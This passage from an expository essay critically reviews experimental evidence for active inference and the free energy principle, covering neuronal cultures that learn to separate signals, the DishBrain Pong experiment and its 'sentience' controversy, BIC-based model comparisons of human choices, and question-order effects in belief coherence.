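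Isomura and colleagues modelled each culture as a simple neural network whose cost function has the same form as variational free energy. In this model, a neuron's firing threshold encodes the prior probability that a signal is on, and its connection strengths encode beliefs about how the signals reach the electrodes. They fitted the model to the first ten sessions and used it to predict the other ninety. In 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the responses in the last session.

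The researchers also changed the neurons' excitability with drugs. In simulations, the network learned to separate the signals when its prior for each one was the correct value, 0.5, but did badly with a prior of 0.2 or 0.8. The cultures also learned worse when a drug made them less or more excitable. This agrees with the model, but many theories would predict that disturbing neural activity with a drug can impair learning.

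The forecast is stronger evidence, because Isomura and colleagues fixed the model before using the later data. Still, they estimated the connections by fitting the same network model to the later responses, rather than measuring them directly. The stimuli were also the same in every session, so the main test did not involve a new situation. In a few further cultures, they varied how thoroughly the signals were mixed, and learning still reduced free energy as predicted.

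The result supports the network model, but how much it supports the Bayesian interpretation is less clear. Because the cost function and the free energy are equivalent, a neuroscientist could make the same forecast from the network's learning rule without mentioning beliefs. Isomura and colleagues reply that the Bayesian reading explains why the rule works, since simpler rules correspond to biased priors and fail at the task. A more informative test would fit a rival learning rule to the same ten sessions and compare the forecasts.

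*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, calls the 2023 study the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. But the cultures couldn't affect what they sensed, so the experiment concerns perception and learning and doesn't test preference priors or expected free energy.

### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, did let their cultures act. Their system, DishBrain, connected mouse neurons, and human neurons grown from stem cells, to a version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and activity in two other regions moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst at 100 pulses per second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable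 stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

The free energy principle suggested the design. If neurons act to avoid surprise, they should learn to hit the ball, because a miss makes their input unpredictable. Kagan and colleagues predicted this even though they gave the cultures nothing they called a reward.

They compared the first 5 minutes of play with the following 15 in 399 sessions:

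| Group | Sessions | Longer rallies over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Dish without cells | 80 | No |
| Neurons with no information about the ball | 42 | No |
| Simulated random paddle | 38 | No |

The human neurons did worse than the dishes without cells at first, but better by the end. The cultures didn't clearly retain what they learned from one day to the next, and seemed to start again in each session.

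A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual stimulation after a miss. Others received silence instead, but the ball still restarted at random. The rest received no feedback, and the ball bounced back so that play continued. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly over time. Those with silent feedback did less well but still outperformed those with none. This ranking fits the theory, since a random restart, even without stimulation, is less predictable than continued play.

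The recordings from the neurons fit less well. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of neural activity as a stand-in for surprise. Entropy rose after unpredictable stimulation, as they had predicted, but it rose even higher after silence, which produced less learning. They reply that entropy inside a culture needn't match the unpredictability of its input, and call their results supportive but "not conclusive".

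The two kinds of feedback differed in rate and duration as well as predictability. The burst after a hit was 20 times as fast as the stimulation after a miss and lasted a fortieth as long. Kagan and colleagues note that rapid firing is known to strengthen connections between neurons, so the burst might have reinforced whatever activity came just before it. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same number of pulses at the same average rate after hits and misses, and varying only their predictability.

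Byrnes complains about the lack of useful claims about the brain, and Leventov replies that DishBrain is hard to make sense of without active inference. The idea for the experiment did come from the theory, which counts in the theory's favour. But reinforcement by rapid stimulation could explain the learning more simply, and Kagan and colleagues have not ruled it out.

Much of the public dispute concerned the word "sentience", and it did not settle why the neurons improved. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty scientists described a widespread negative reaction among researchers. In their reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) deny overselling their work and say they used "sentience" in a technical sense, which the original article had defined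 as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. They acknowledge leaving out some earlier research. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre (2022) described the cultures' behaviour as simple circuit responses, interesting but unsurprising.

### Models fitted to people's choices

Psychologists can compare active inference with its rivals by fitting each model to the same choices. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* did this for each participant in a decision-making experiment. The active inference model had five adjustable parameters, while a model-free reinforcement learner had two and a model-based one had three.

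A model with more parameters usually fits better, so the comparison used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises them:

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the probability the fitted model gives to those choices. Lower scores are better. With 100 choices, a five-parameter model has to make the data 1,000 times as probable as a two-parameter model does to get the same score.

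The penalty doesn't make the comparison entirely fair. The active inference model had three parameters that separately weighted reward and two kinds of information, whereas standard EFE fixes their relative weights. Neither reinforcement learner had a parameter for curiosity. A better score for active inference could therefore mean only that people value information, and a reinforcement learner with an exploration bonus might do just as well.

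*Decision-Making in Repeated Games* (December 2025) describes studies in which the parameters of fitted models distinguished people with psychiatric disorders from healthy people, and expert athletes from novices. A parameter can help with diagnosis even if the brain doesn't compute free energy, so these results are only weak evidence that it does. The paper adds that few researchers have tested active inference models of social behaviour.

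Reviewers disagree about the record of active inference. *Active Inference in Psychology and Psychiatry* (2024) describes rapid progress and lists applications to emotions, illusions, communication and consciousness. But a framework that could fit anything would also have many applications, so the number of applications is little evidence that active inference explains anything. *Prediction in action* tries to answer the complaint that active inference lacks distinctive, falsifiable predictions and a clear empirical basis. In *Predictive coding in psychopathology*, Alotaibi reviews the closely related theory of predictive coding and finds that it has had uneven results in explaining schizophrenia, autism, and mood and anxiety disorders.

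### Beliefs that don't fit together

Leventov himself objects mainly that most agents probably can't combine all their beliefs into one coherent probability distribution. The problem of the three meetings showed how preferences can fail to fit together in this way. For beliefs, he cites research that models human judgement with the mathematics of quantum theory, and he thinks the ultimate theory of decisions should use the same mathematics.

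Some of that research studies how the order of questions affects answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans said that Bill Clinton was honest when the question came first, and 57% said so when it followed the same question about Al Gore. If people had fixed opinions about both men and reported them, the order wouldn't matter, so order effects rule out the simplest model, in which one unchanging distribution covers both answers. They don't prove that anyone needs quantum probability, since thinking about Gore could change what people believe about Clinton.

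The objection shows that evidence can count against active inference if the theory includes the claim that one fixed distribution covers all of an agent's beliefs. A modeller can avoid conflict with the evidence by adding a variable for the order of the questions and giving each order its own probabilities. But if the modeller chooses those probabilities after seeing the answers, the model will fit any poll results.

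Leventov suggests that active inference might still describe a coherent "thread" of an agent's thinking. A modeller would have to say in advance which beliefs belong to the same thread, because threads chosen afterwards could again fit any behaviour.
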